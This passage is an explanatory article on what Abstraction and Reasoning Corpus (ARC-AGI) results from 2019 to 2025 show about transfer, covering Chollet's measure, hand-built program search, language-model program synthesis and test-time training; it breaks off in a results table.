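# What results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, 2019 to 2025, show about transfer to new tasks

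## What does an ARC puzzle ask, and what would count as transfer?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small grid puzzles that test whether a person or a computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then at Google, published it in November 2019 with a long paper on what intelligence means and how to measure it. The corpus is now called ARC-AGI, with AGI standing for artificial general intelligence, and the ARC Prize foundation has run yearly competitions on it since 2024. Of its three versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive games.

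Most people find the original puzzles easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Programs did very poorly on them for about five years, and then their scores rose. The rise is evidence of transfer if the programs used something they had learned elsewhere to solve something new. Whether they did depends on what a solver is given with each puzzle and what it must supply itself.

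### One puzzle, worked through

A puzzle, or task, consists of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs. Each grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs usually receive as digits. *ARC Prize 2024*, the report on the foundation's first competition, gives a median of three demonstration pairs per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). For each test input, the solver must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets two attempts.

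Only an exact match counts, so an answer with one wrong cell in a 900-cell grid fails. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that ARC gives no partial credit because a roughly right answer is not good enough in many real situations.

Here is a small invented example, with 0 for an empty cell.

```
Demonstration 1   Demonstration 2   Demonstration 3   Test

0 2 0 0           3 3 0 0           0 0 0 0           6 0 0 6 6
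0 0 0 0           0 0 0 3           0 4 4 0           6 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 2           0 3 0 3           0 4 4 0           0 0 6 0 0
0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0 0


6 6 6 0 6

Output: 2 2       Output: 3 3 3     Output: 4         Output: ?
```

Several rules fit the first demonstration. The output might be a strip with one cell for every coloured cell in the input, one for every row that contains colour, or one for every separate blob. The second demonstration has five coloured cells but a strip of three, which rules out counting cells. Counting rows still fits, because three rows contain colour, but it does not fit the third demonstration, where two rows contain colour and the strip has a single cell. Counting blobs fits all three. The test input has five blobs, so the answer is a strip of five 6s.

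The test grid differs from every demonstration in size and colour, and its five blobs are more than any demonstration has. A solver that counted rows would answer with four cells and score nothing. One that counted columns would answer with five, because every column of the test grid contains colour, and would score full marks even though the third demonstration contradicts its rule.

Even so, some ambiguity remains. The demonstrations never show two cells that touch only at a corner, so a solver can't tell whether such a pair makes one blob or two. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, an extended version of the benchmark, call ARC tasks "generally underspecified" because a different rule may fit the demonstrations as well as the one the designer had in mind. Repeated attempts offer some protection. The original 2019 rules allowed three, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of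 Intelligence*, explained as a way to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and for slips in filling in the grid.

The invented puzzle needs no words and no facts about the world. It does need some notion of a blob as a single thing, and it needs counting. Chollet tried to write down everything of this kind that a solver may have to bring, and he took his list from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues developed to describe what humans know from birth or very early childhood. It has four parts:

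- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour belong together, an object persists when noise or another shape covers part of it, and contact matters (a growing line may rebound from an obstacle).
- Goals. Some pairs look like the start and finish of a purposeful process, such as finding an efficient path. Chollet thought this notion useful for ARC but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. Tasks involve counting, sorting and comparing, with quantities below about ten.
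- Geometry and topology. Tasks use lines, symmetries, rotations, changes of scale, and the difference between inside and outside.

The list is meant to make the test fair by letting people and programs start from the same assumptions. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what people know innately, and that ARC may not capture it well.

### Public tasks and hidden tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, which ARC Prize now divides into four sets.

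| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Shows the format and the core knowledge that the tasks assume |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Lets researchers check their own progress |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | ARC Prize, plus companies whose models receive the tasks over the internet | Scores commercial models |
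| Private evaluation | 100, harder | ARC Prize | Scores competition entries offline |

Chollet hides tasks because of a problem with earlier attempts to give machines human intelligence tests. A programmer who can see the questions can do the reasoning and write the solution into the program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that answered geometric puzzles. Models that learn from data raise a similar problem, because anyone can add public tasks to the training data. Beger and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and think other leading models have probably had similar exposure.

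Keeping the test tasks private only partly protects them. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers sent roughly 10,000 scores back to participants. A team that keeps the changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it gradually fits its system to those 100 puzzles without seeing them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, list this leakage among the weaknesses of the first version. They add that the public evaluation tasks have generally turned out easier than the private ones. A higher score on the public tasks may therefore be due to memorisation or just to easier puzzles.

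Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) raise a later worry in *ARC Prize 2025*. They argue that even if no hidden task has leaked, a model trained heavily on the public tasks can score well on hidden tasks that closely resemble them, without coping with much that is new to it. They believe this has happened with both static versions of ARC. Their evidence is a trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's standard colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The trace is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC data before. It doesn't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without that exposure, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot quantify the effect.

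### Skill that money can buy

These precautions about exposure follow from Chollet's argument in the 2019 paper that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence. He reasoned that a developer can reach any level of skill by building in prior knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.

Chollet's example of skill that comes from hand-built knowledge is chess. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a chess-playing machine would need planning, learning and many other abilities that human players use. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with hand-built knowledge and search, and neither the program nor the lessons of building it carried over to anything except similar board games. To illustrate skill that comes from training data, Chollet imagined a lookup table that stores every situation it encounters and responds to a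 new one with the action attached to the most similar entry. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but its ability to handle novelty would not improve, because that ability is fixed by its measure of similarity. He thought OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, was not very different. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to defeat it.

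Inferring intelligence from skill works well for people, which may be why the inference is hard to give up. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through some general ability to learn, but a machine may have acquired it in another way.

Chollet therefore wanted to measure generalisation, the handling of situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguished several degrees. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions doesn't generalise at all, because the list already covers every position it can meet. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on others shows local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that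 could make coffee in any kitchen would show it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things. He intended ARC to measure broad generalisation.

Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. He called the ability to handle the second kind developer-aware generalisation, which treats the developer as part of the system being tested. ARC uses hidden tasks to test for it. If a programmer has studied 800 public puzzles and written a useful operation for each, a hidden puzzle that one of those operations solves is new to the program but hardly new to the programmer.

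### The measure in symbols

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks that require adaptation. He formalized this with a quantity from algorithmic information theory, *H*(*a*), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *a*. *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *a* when given *b* as input.

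For a given task, let *S* be the shortest program that solves the test situations well enough, and *D* the shortest program that fits the training examples perfectly. Let *A*₀ be the system before training, *A*ₜ the system at training step *t*, and *d*ₜ the data that arrive at that step. Generalisation difficulty (*GD*), priors (*P*) and experience (*E*) are then

$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid D,A_0)}{H(S)} \qquad P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid A_0)}{H(S)} \qquad E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\Big[H(S\mid A_t)-H(S\mid A_t,d_t)\Big]$$

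Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the original system and the simplest program that fits the examples. In the invented puzzle, the simplest program that fits the first two demonstrations might count rows. The correct program counts blobs and has little in common with a row counter, so most of the solution is still missing and the difficulty is high. The third demonstration rules out the row counter, which lowers the difficulty. *P* is the share of the solution that the system contained from the start. *E* is the sum of the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training.

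The intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving task *T*, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. Each *C* is a possible sequence of training examples that brings the system up to that level, and *p* is the probability of that sequence. A system that reaches the level only with improbable sequences therefore scores lower.

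To illustrate the ratio with made-up numbers, suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long. One system starts with 20 of those bits and gets another 30 from the demonstrations, and the puzzle's difficulty for this system is 0.5. Its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. A second system starts with 80 bits and gets 10 more. Its difficulty is only 0.1 because it started so close to the answer, so its ratio is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. Both systems solve the puzzle and get the same mark on ARC, but the first system's ratio is about nine times as high.

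Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real system, because no program can compute *H*, or even approximate it to within a fixed error, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*. He also shows that the ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the length of a shortest program does. Adding a constant to both lengths can change a ratio greatly, so the usual defence, that a change of language adds only a constant, doesn't help here. If a task's generalisation difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and another language adds a million to both lengths, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1, though the task is the same. Gurevich allows that one could fix a language, but *H* would still be uncomputable, and he concludes that the formalism can serve as inspiration and little more.

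The objection seems right, but it harms ARC less than one might expect because the benchmark never used the formula. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not quantified the generalisation difficulty of any ARC task. He tried instead to limit the other terms through the benchmark's design. The small number of demonstrations limits experience within a task, the list of core knowledge limits the priors a task calls for, and the hidden sets are meant to keep generalisation difficulty from collapsing.

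But the design controls only what comes with the puzzle, not what a system learned beforehand. Chollet's guidelines for such a test exclude systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. That clearly rules out a language model trained on much of the internet, very likely including hundreds of ARC puzzles. Most of the scores that attracted attention after 2023 come from systems with some such preparation, so their ARC percentages measure skill with *P* and *E* unknown.

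### Three distances

"Transfer" can cover a short step or a very long one, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

Within-task generalisation is the step from a puzzle's demonstration pairs to its test input. In the example above, that means going from three small grids to a larger one with a new colour. Beger and colleagues read Chollet's "skill acquisition" in this sense, with the demonstrations as the experience and the rule as the skill.

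Transfer between tasks means using what was learned on some ARC puzzles to solve others with different rules. For example, a system that learned to pick out connected blobs in a puzzle about recolouring the largest one could use that ability in a puzzle about counting them. Chollet's framework also expresses the distance between two tasks, as *H*(*S*₂ | *S*₁)/*H*(*S*₂), the share of the second task's solution that the first task's solution leaves unexplained. Reviewers used a more practical test when tasks were selected for ARC-AGI-2, treating two puzzles as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. ARC-AGI-1's makers describe no such filter, and they acknowledge that a number of its simpler tasks overlap with patterns found elsewhere. Some transfer between its tasks may therefore be between very similar puzzles.

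Transfer between domains means applying what was learned on one kind of problem to another kind. For example, a model that learned to count from text and computer code might apply counting to ARC grids, or practice on ARC grids might improve a model's work on other kinds of problems.

An ARC score directly measures only the first of these. A solver earns each point by using the demonstrations to produce a correct output. Even then, the rule must be new to the solver, since a system that has seen a near-copy of the puzzle may be relying more on recall than on inference.

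A score can only suggest that transfer between tasks occurred. A model that trains on the 400 public training tasks and then solves 40 hidden ones may have carried over a great deal or nothing, and its score would be the same. To find out, one has to compare the same system's results with and without the earlier tasks. Chollet did not expect practice on the training set to help people with the evaluation set, though he noted that this would need testing. Programs add a further complication, because a developer can do the carrying over by studying the public tasks and choosing which operations to build in.

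The score is even weaker evidence of transfer between domains. Test designers establish validity by showing that results on a test predict performance elsewhere, and Chollet listed the lack of any such demonstration among ARC's weaknesses. He conjectured that a system that solved ARC at a human level could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally call for human intelligence. He reasoned that human results on similar tests predict success across many activities, but he had rejected the same inference from people to machines in the case of chess. He warned that his claims might fail as Newell's hopes had failed, especially if ARC turned out to be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts.

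In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, Mitchell (2021) thought ARC promising but argued that research concentrated on any one domain risks overfitting to it, so researchers should test each system on several domains. This seems to be the only way to find out whether a system's abilities transfer between domains.

### How precise is a score on 100 tasks?

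Both hidden sets of ARC-AGI-1 are small, and this limits what anyone can read into a few percentage points. Suppose that a system solves 75 of 100 tasks, and treat those tasks as a random draw from all the puzzles that the designers might have written. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the one that an endless supply of puzzles would give, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{100}}\approx 0.043$$

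or a little over 4 points. A 95% interval by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions that Beger and colleagues also use, runs from about 66% to 82%. On the 400 public evaluation tasks the standard error would be half as large, about 2.2 points.

In the 2024 competition, the two best entries scored 55.5% and 53.5% on the private set of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the two-point gap may come down to two puzzles, so the order of the two teams is almost no evidence of which method was better. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% over that year. That rise is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so luck in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for it.

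The same calculation helps interpret the gaps between public and hidden scores. ARC Prize regards a result as overfit when the two differ by more than 10 points. An entry by Jeremy Berman scored 58.5% on the public evaluation set and 53.6% on the semi-private set, a gap of no more than one standard error. An entry by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% and 47.5%. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it, although the public tasks are easier, which could account for part of it.

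These figures also don't show that a model may solve different puzzles each time it runs. Beger and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice on the 400 public training tasks, under a stricter standard that required five different uses of each rule. It passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both.

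## How far did program search get, and who did the generalising?

Most of the systems that made any progress on ARC between 2020 and 2023 used program search. They generated candidate programs, ran each one on a puzzle's demonstration inputs, and kept those that reproduced the demonstration outputs. They then ran a surviving program on the test input to produce the answer. The candidates were written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language with operations that someone had chosen for transforming grids, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or filling the inside of a shape.

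The right language can make a puzzle very easy. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, list the operations of PeARL, a language they wrote for ARC. One counts the connected objects in a grid, another finds the commonest colour apart from black, and a third draws a strip of a given length in a given colour. Together they solve the blob-counting puzzle:

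```
countToX( countComponents(grid), topcol(grid) )
```

On the test grid, this program counts five blobs and draws five 6s. The demonstrations don't show whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same blob. The program treats them as separate because Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote the counting operation to group only cells that share a side.

### The winner of 2020

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, ran the first ARC competition over three months in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the username icecuber, and researchers now use that name for his program. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put its score at 20.6% on the private set. Wind wrote 42 operations, or 142 if each variant counts separately (erasing a colour has ten variants, one for each colour). Every operation takes one grid and returns one grid. After some preparation, such as guessing the size of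 the output, the program works through each puzzle as follows:

1. It applies every operation to all of the puzzle's input grids at once, including the test input, and stores each set of results as a "piece".
2. It applies every operation again to each new piece, up to a depth of four. If a result duplicates an earlier piece, as when two half-turns restore the original grid, the program does not extend it further.
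3. It compares every piece with the demonstration outputs. A piece that matches all of them is a candidate solution, and it already contains an answer for the test input.
4. If no piece matches, it lays several pieces over one another with their empty cells transparent, choosing at each step the piece that best fits the cells it has not yet explained.
5. It ranks the candidates by simplicity and submits the best three, as the rules then allowed.

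None of this uses machine learning. The program starts every puzzle in the same state, so solving one puzzle does not affect how it handles the next.

The limit of four operations comes from how quickly the number of possible programs grows with length. In a language with 100 operations, each added step multiplies that number by 100, so there are 100 million programs of length four. A computer that tested a million programs a second would get through them in under two minutes. Length five would take almost three hours, length six about 12 days, and length ten about three million years.

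Wind's 142 variants would give about 407 million chains of length four. The program discards duplicates and holds at most about ten million pieces. Using only operations on single grids also saves a lot of computation, because an operation that combined any two of ten million pieces would have some 50 trillion pairs to try. Wind left such combinations to the overlay step at the end. *MADIL* (2025), which presents a solver that looks for compact descriptions of the grids, says that existing brute-force searches reach three or four steps. A brute-force search in the same language would have to go 46 steps deep to find some of the solutions that MADIL found.

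When a program search cannot go deeper, its designer can still make each operation do more. If the search is limited to four steps, and finding the largest object and cropping the grid to it takes one operation instead of three, three steps are left for the rest of the puzzle instead of one. The tighter the limit on depth, the more of the solution people write into the language themselves.

### Three slow years

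The alternatives to search did much worse in 2020. According to the organisers, no deep learning entry scored above 1%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's new large language model, scored 0% when given the puzzles directly. The second-place program also used search. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which presents a set of ARC-style puzzles sorted by concept, describes it as a genetic algorithm that looked for successful chains of 50 hand-written operations. Combining the top two programs gave about 31%, which was still the record in the spring of 2023.

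Lab42, a Swiss AI laboratory, organised the next two contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023. By the end of 2023 the best score was 33%, only about two points higher than the two leading programs of 2020 could score together. (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, which is inconsistent with both figures.) A method based on neural networks, described in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), helped to win the 2023 ARCathon, so search was not responsible for all of the late progress.

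The best-known ARC language from these years is Michael Hodel's. Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, a software company's account of its own attempt at the benchmark, counts 160 operations in it. Hodel's published code defines the operations and gives hand-written solutions to the puzzles, as the programmer Ciro Santilli notes, but it does not search for solutions. It therefore shows that a person who understands a puzzle can express the solution in this language. A program given only the demonstrations would have to search among about 655 million possible chains of four operations.

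At least one 2020 entry solved 49% of the private tasks when the entries are counted as a group, which is much better than any entry did alone. Nobody could have submitted that score, because picking the right entry for each task requires knowing the answers. Some of those tasks must also have been solved by luck. *Formal Fields* (Basaldúa, 2020), a paper by one of the participants, mentions almost a thousand entrants, who could each submit three times a day for three months.

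Neural networks contributed almost nothing to the 49%, so enumeration with a suitable hand-made vocabulary was enough to solve about half of the private set. If the semi-private set is similar, a later system could score in the forties without solving any puzzle that the 2020 methods couldn't. When ARC Prize built the second version, it removed or redesigned evaluation tasks that were too open to brute-force search, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

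### The author's share and the program's share

Because icecuber learns nothing from one puzzle to the next, any transfer between tasks had to come from Wind himself. Basaldúa, relying on what Wind told other participants, writes that Wind spent time "guessing what the unseen ideas could be" and added those ideas to his language. Basaldúa built his own language in a similar way, starting with easy public puzzles and extending it to harder ones. It could solve at least 131 of the 800 public puzzles, and he guessed that its limit was about 150. He thought the rest were impossible without new operations, and that his rivals' languages had the same limitation.

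Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also say that they first drew up a taxonomy of ARC tasks, because they thought that knowing the common concepts was vital to designing a good language. Some of PeARL's operations seem to come from this taxonomy, such as one that picks out the object with the most enclosed holes. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, an essay on the site of the machine-learning company Weights & Biases, compares such languages to feature engineering, the older practice of designing a model's inputs by hand for one particular task.

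Chollet's measure allows a rough comparison between what icecuber's search finds and what was built into the system. Picking out one program of four operations in a language of 100 takes 4 × log₂ 100, or about 27 bits, and that is all the search has to find. The definitions of the operations were built in, and they are much longer. A routine that finds connected objects takes perhaps a dozen lines of ordinary code, which is thousands of bits as written. By this accounting, icecuber's search contributes little compared with its priors.

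But neither Wind nor his program, icecuber, had seen the 100 private tasks, as developer-aware generalisation requires, and icecuber solved about 20 of them. Wind had to anticipate which concepts would recur, but he did not know how they would be combined. The program had to work that out for each task from a few demonstrations. Basaldúa's search likewise found programs for 22 public puzzles for which he had not written a solution.

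Many of the operations are also fair under ARC's own rules, which let a solver start with core knowledge such as objects, counting and symmetry. The objection is stronger for operations that nobody would have thought of without looking at ARC puzzles.

It is hard to measure how much studying the public evaluation tasks helped developers. MADIL's developer studied only the training tasks, and *MADIL* reports that the solver got 59 of the 400 public evaluation tasks right, against 117 for icecuber. But the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to what their developers had studied. Icecuber's own results are a little more useful. It solved 29% of the public evaluation tasks and 20.6% of the private ones, a gap of just under two standard errors. Such a gap would be expected if Wind had fitted his language to the public tasks, but the public set is also easier, and chance may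 explain some of the difference. Basaldúa also thought that three months of repeated submissions had left the private tasks "not really unseen".

The program seems to have generalised within each task, while its author did nearly all of the transfer between tasks. This helps explain why progress stalled, since the author had to think of each unfamiliar notion in a hidden puzzle beforehand. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* expresses doubt that even a much larger set of operations would bring heuristic search near human performance.

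One solution would be a program that extends its own language. DreamCoder, a system from 2020, does this by turning what it learns from the programs it finds into new operations. It also trains a neural network to guide the next search. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted it to ARC and solved three times as many puzzles as an earlier attempt. They still had to supply the starting language, PeARL, and they took some of its operations from Wind.

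### Language models as program writers

Large language models removed the need for a special language. A model that has learned from human-written code can propose candidates in Python, and because it has some idea of what a sensible program looks like, far fewer candidates are needed. (Writing down a rule and running it is called induction, as opposed to transduction, in which a model predicts the output grid directly. Some of the strongest systems of 2024 combined the two.)

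In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them on the demonstrations. ARC Prize gives his score as 43% on the semi-private set. Icecuber scored half as much, though on a different hidden set. It could hold nearly 5,000 times as many candidates, but each of Greenblatt's took far more computing to produce.

Jeremy Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, describes a system that revises its best attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 first writes up to 250 Python functions for a puzzle. The system ranks them by how many demonstration outputs they reproduce exactly, and then by how many cells they get right. It gives the best functions back to the model in new prompts to improve on, and this continues for up to four generations.

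Selecting only the top-scoring functions can discard an idea the solution needs. Berman imagines a puzzle on which 30 functions reproduce the first two demonstrations and only one reproduces the third. Picking the ten best would discard that one. Part of each run therefore puts several functions into one prompt, chosen so that every demonstration has at least one function that solves it. A puzzle can use up to 500 functions.

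The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set in December 2024, about ten points more than Greenblatt's. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from revision, because Berman also used a different model. He ran one direct comparison on 60 training puzzles, with 200 model calls per puzzle. Four generations of 50 functions solved 45 puzzles, and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman reported 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, using newer models and plain English instructions instead of Python.

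Human authors contribute much less to these systems. For example, nobody wrote an operation for counting blobs. Berman supplied knowledge about the puzzles mainly through the prompt, for which he tried many worked examples and kept the one that helped most often. The model learned how to rotate a grid or trace a connected shape in training, so this is plausibly transfer from ordinary code to ARC. However, the models may also have learned from Wind's and Hodel's ARC languages and the public puzzles, which are all on the web.

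The models also depended heavily on checking their programs against the demonstrations. Berman found that most of the reasoning in Sonnet's responses was full of false statements, but the system could discard the programs that failed and keep the few that worked. He pointed out that ARC is unusual because a candidate solution is easy to verify. Most arguments and plans can't be tested in a comparable way, so a good score from this method is weak evidence of how well the same model would handle them.

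### Learning from failed programs

Both systems left the model unchanged. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, instead trained models on the results of their own searches. In their system, SOAR, a model writes 3,000 Python programs for each of the 400 public training puzzles, then is given their errors and makes 3,000 attempts to repair them. The paper won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

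For most puzzles, none of the model's programs is correct, so correct programs alone would provide little training data. SOAR therefore changes the puzzle to fit the program. For example, the model might write a program that counts rows when the puzzle requires counting blobs. Keeping the input grids and replacing each output with the program's output creates a valid row-counting puzzle that the program solves. CodeIt, an earlier system that searched in Hodel's language, had used the same method. With 6,000 attempts on each of 400 puzzles, SOAR could collect 2.4 million such examples per round. Pourcel and colleagues kept at most 50 per puzzle, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate, to add variety. They also trained the model on successful repairs. The improved model then ran the next search.

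The results show how the same models did on the 400 public evaluation puzzles with and without practice on the training puzzles, a comparison that an ordinary ARC score lacks. The smallest, a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, solved 14.25% without practice and 33% with it. Across five models the gain was between 10 and 19 percentage points. Here the models themselves carried something over from one set of puzzles to the other, without anyone choosing the operations. Earlier exposure to the evaluation puzzles cannot by itself explain the improvement, since each model had the same exposure before and after practice.

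It is less clear what carried over. The models may have learned concepts that the two sets share, or they may mainly have become better at writing grid-handling code in the form that ARC requires. Some of the improvement also came from other models. The small Qwen reached 33% after training on programs that all five models wrote over several rounds, but only 19.9% after training on its own programs from an early round. Two more rounds of training on the evaluation puzzles, without their answers, added three to five points. Combining the programs of all five models then gave 52%. Pourcel and colleagues correctly stress that they used no human-written solutions, but people made the 400 training puzzles and wrote much of the code from which the models had first learned Python. They tested SOAR only on ARC.

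### The search budget behind a score

The small Qwen model also shows how much a score depends on the number of attempts. Before any practice, it solved 1% of the evaluation puzzles with one program each, 5.63% with 6,000 independent programs, and 14.25% when half of the 6,000 were repairs, all without any change to the model.

| System | Source of the programs | Candidates per puzzle | Score | Task set |
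|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 142 variants of hand-written operations | Up to about 10 million | 20.6% | Private |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o | 2,048 | 43% | Semi-private |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Up to 500 | 53.6% | Semi-private |
| Small Qwen model, no practice | The model | 6,000 | 14.25% | Public evaluation |
| SOAR, five models combined | The trained models | 30,000 in each round | 52% | Public evaluation |

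Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of points. ARC Prize estimated that about 100 million programs per puzzle might be enough to reach 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so the estimate implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling. If the estimate is right, the same model with the same prompt could score 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle and 85% with 100 million.

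This is why ARC Prize warned, when OpenAI's o1 model showed a similar curve, that single benchmark scores would become "more and more deceiving". Chollet's formula does not help here, because it counts priors and experience but not computing. By that formula, a system that needs 100 million attempts is no less intelligent than one that needs 500, if both start with the same knowledge and see the same examples. The contest allowed Berman $10,000 for 500 puzzles. That is $20 per puzzle, or four cents per program if he used all 500 programs on each one. At that price, 100 million programs would cost $4 million per puzzle.

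The estimate may also be too optimistic, since it assumes the model would eventually write a correct program for nearly every puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues found that their small model, before training, stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts.

A longer search also finds more programs that fit the demonstrations by accident. Suppose that wrong counting rules for the blob puzzle produce each number from one to five equally often. One in 125 would match all three demonstrations by luck, so a search that tried 1,000 of them would find about eight. Such accidents are much rarer in puzzles with larger outputs, but a solver still has to choose among the candidates it finds. SOAR chooses by a vote weighted towards programs that fit more of the demonstrations. Its combined pool contained the correct grid for 57.25% of the evaluation puzzles, but the vote picked it for only 52%, so SOAR failed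 21 puzzles for which it had produced the right answer.

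## What does training a model on each puzzle at test time add?

Greenblatt's and Berman's systems left their language models unchanged, whereas test-time training changes the model for each puzzle. The system first trains the model briefly on that puzzle's demonstration pairs. After the model answers, the system restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who compete as MindsAI, brought this method to ARC in 2023. Their entry scored 55.5% in the 2024 competition, though their paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, gives 58%. They were ineligible for a prize because they did not publish their code, so first place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% with their own version of test-time training.

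In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues compare test-time training to program search because both recombine parts the system already has. Program search builds long combinations of a few general operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of the vast number of specialised patterns in a language model's weights.

### From three demonstrations to 250 training examples

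Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a full procedure. They used Meta's Llama 3 models, with one to eight billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Prior fine-tuning. They trained the model on a large collection of ARC-like puzzles. This happens once, before the model meets any test puzzle.
2. Leave-one-out puzzles. Given a new puzzle, the system sets one demonstration pair aside and uses it as the test of a smaller puzzle, with the remaining pairs as demonstrations. It does this for each pair in turn. The system has the output of the pair it set aside, so it can train the model on the correct answer.
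3. Augmentation. The system makes altered copies of each smaller puzzle by changing all its grids in the same way. It has 20 such changes, including rotations, reflections, shifts and enlargements, and it also swaps colours at random and reorders the demonstrations.
4. Weight update. The model goes through these examples twice. The original weights stay fixed, and the training changes only an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights. Each puzzle gets its own adapter.
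5. Prediction. The adapted model answers the real puzzle in several rotated and reflected versions, and the system reverses the change in each answer.
6. Voting. The system keeps the three most frequent answers for each kind of rotation or reflection, and submits the two most frequent among those.

The blob-counting puzzle shows what the model can learn from the second step. Suppose the system sets aside the third demonstration. The other two fit both counting rows and counting blobs, so a model that tends to count rows would answer the third with two 4s. The correct output is a single 4, so the update makes that answer more probable and two 4s less probable. The model should then be less likely to count rows on the real test grid.

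Three demonstrations yield three leave-one-out puzzles, or six if the two remaining demonstrations can come in either order. Using 20 transformations as well as the unchanged version of each puzzle brings the total to 6 × 21, or 126. The ten colours can be rearranged in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, so the total could in principle exceed 450 million, although many of these puzzles would be identical if the original had few colours. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 examples per puzzle. Training and prediction together took about seven minutes per puzzle on one data-centre graphics processor.

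All of these examples come from the same three pairs, so they contain no new observations of the rule. The augmentation instead adds the assumption that a puzzle still makes sense after every grid in it is rotated or recoloured.

Some of the 20 changes preserve the original rule less well. One attaches a mirror image to the right of every grid. In the first demonstration of the blob puzzle, one coloured cell lies on the right edge, so it merges with its reflection. The enlarged input then has three blobs but the enlarged output has four cells, so counting blobs no longer gives the right answer. The altered puzzle still has a consistent rule, which is to count the blobs in the left half and mirror the strip.

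### Results with and without the update

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the procedure with a one-billion-parameter model on 80 of the public evaluation tasks. (The paper prints some of these counts with percent signs.)

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Prior fine-tuning only | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Full method without the transformations | 13 |
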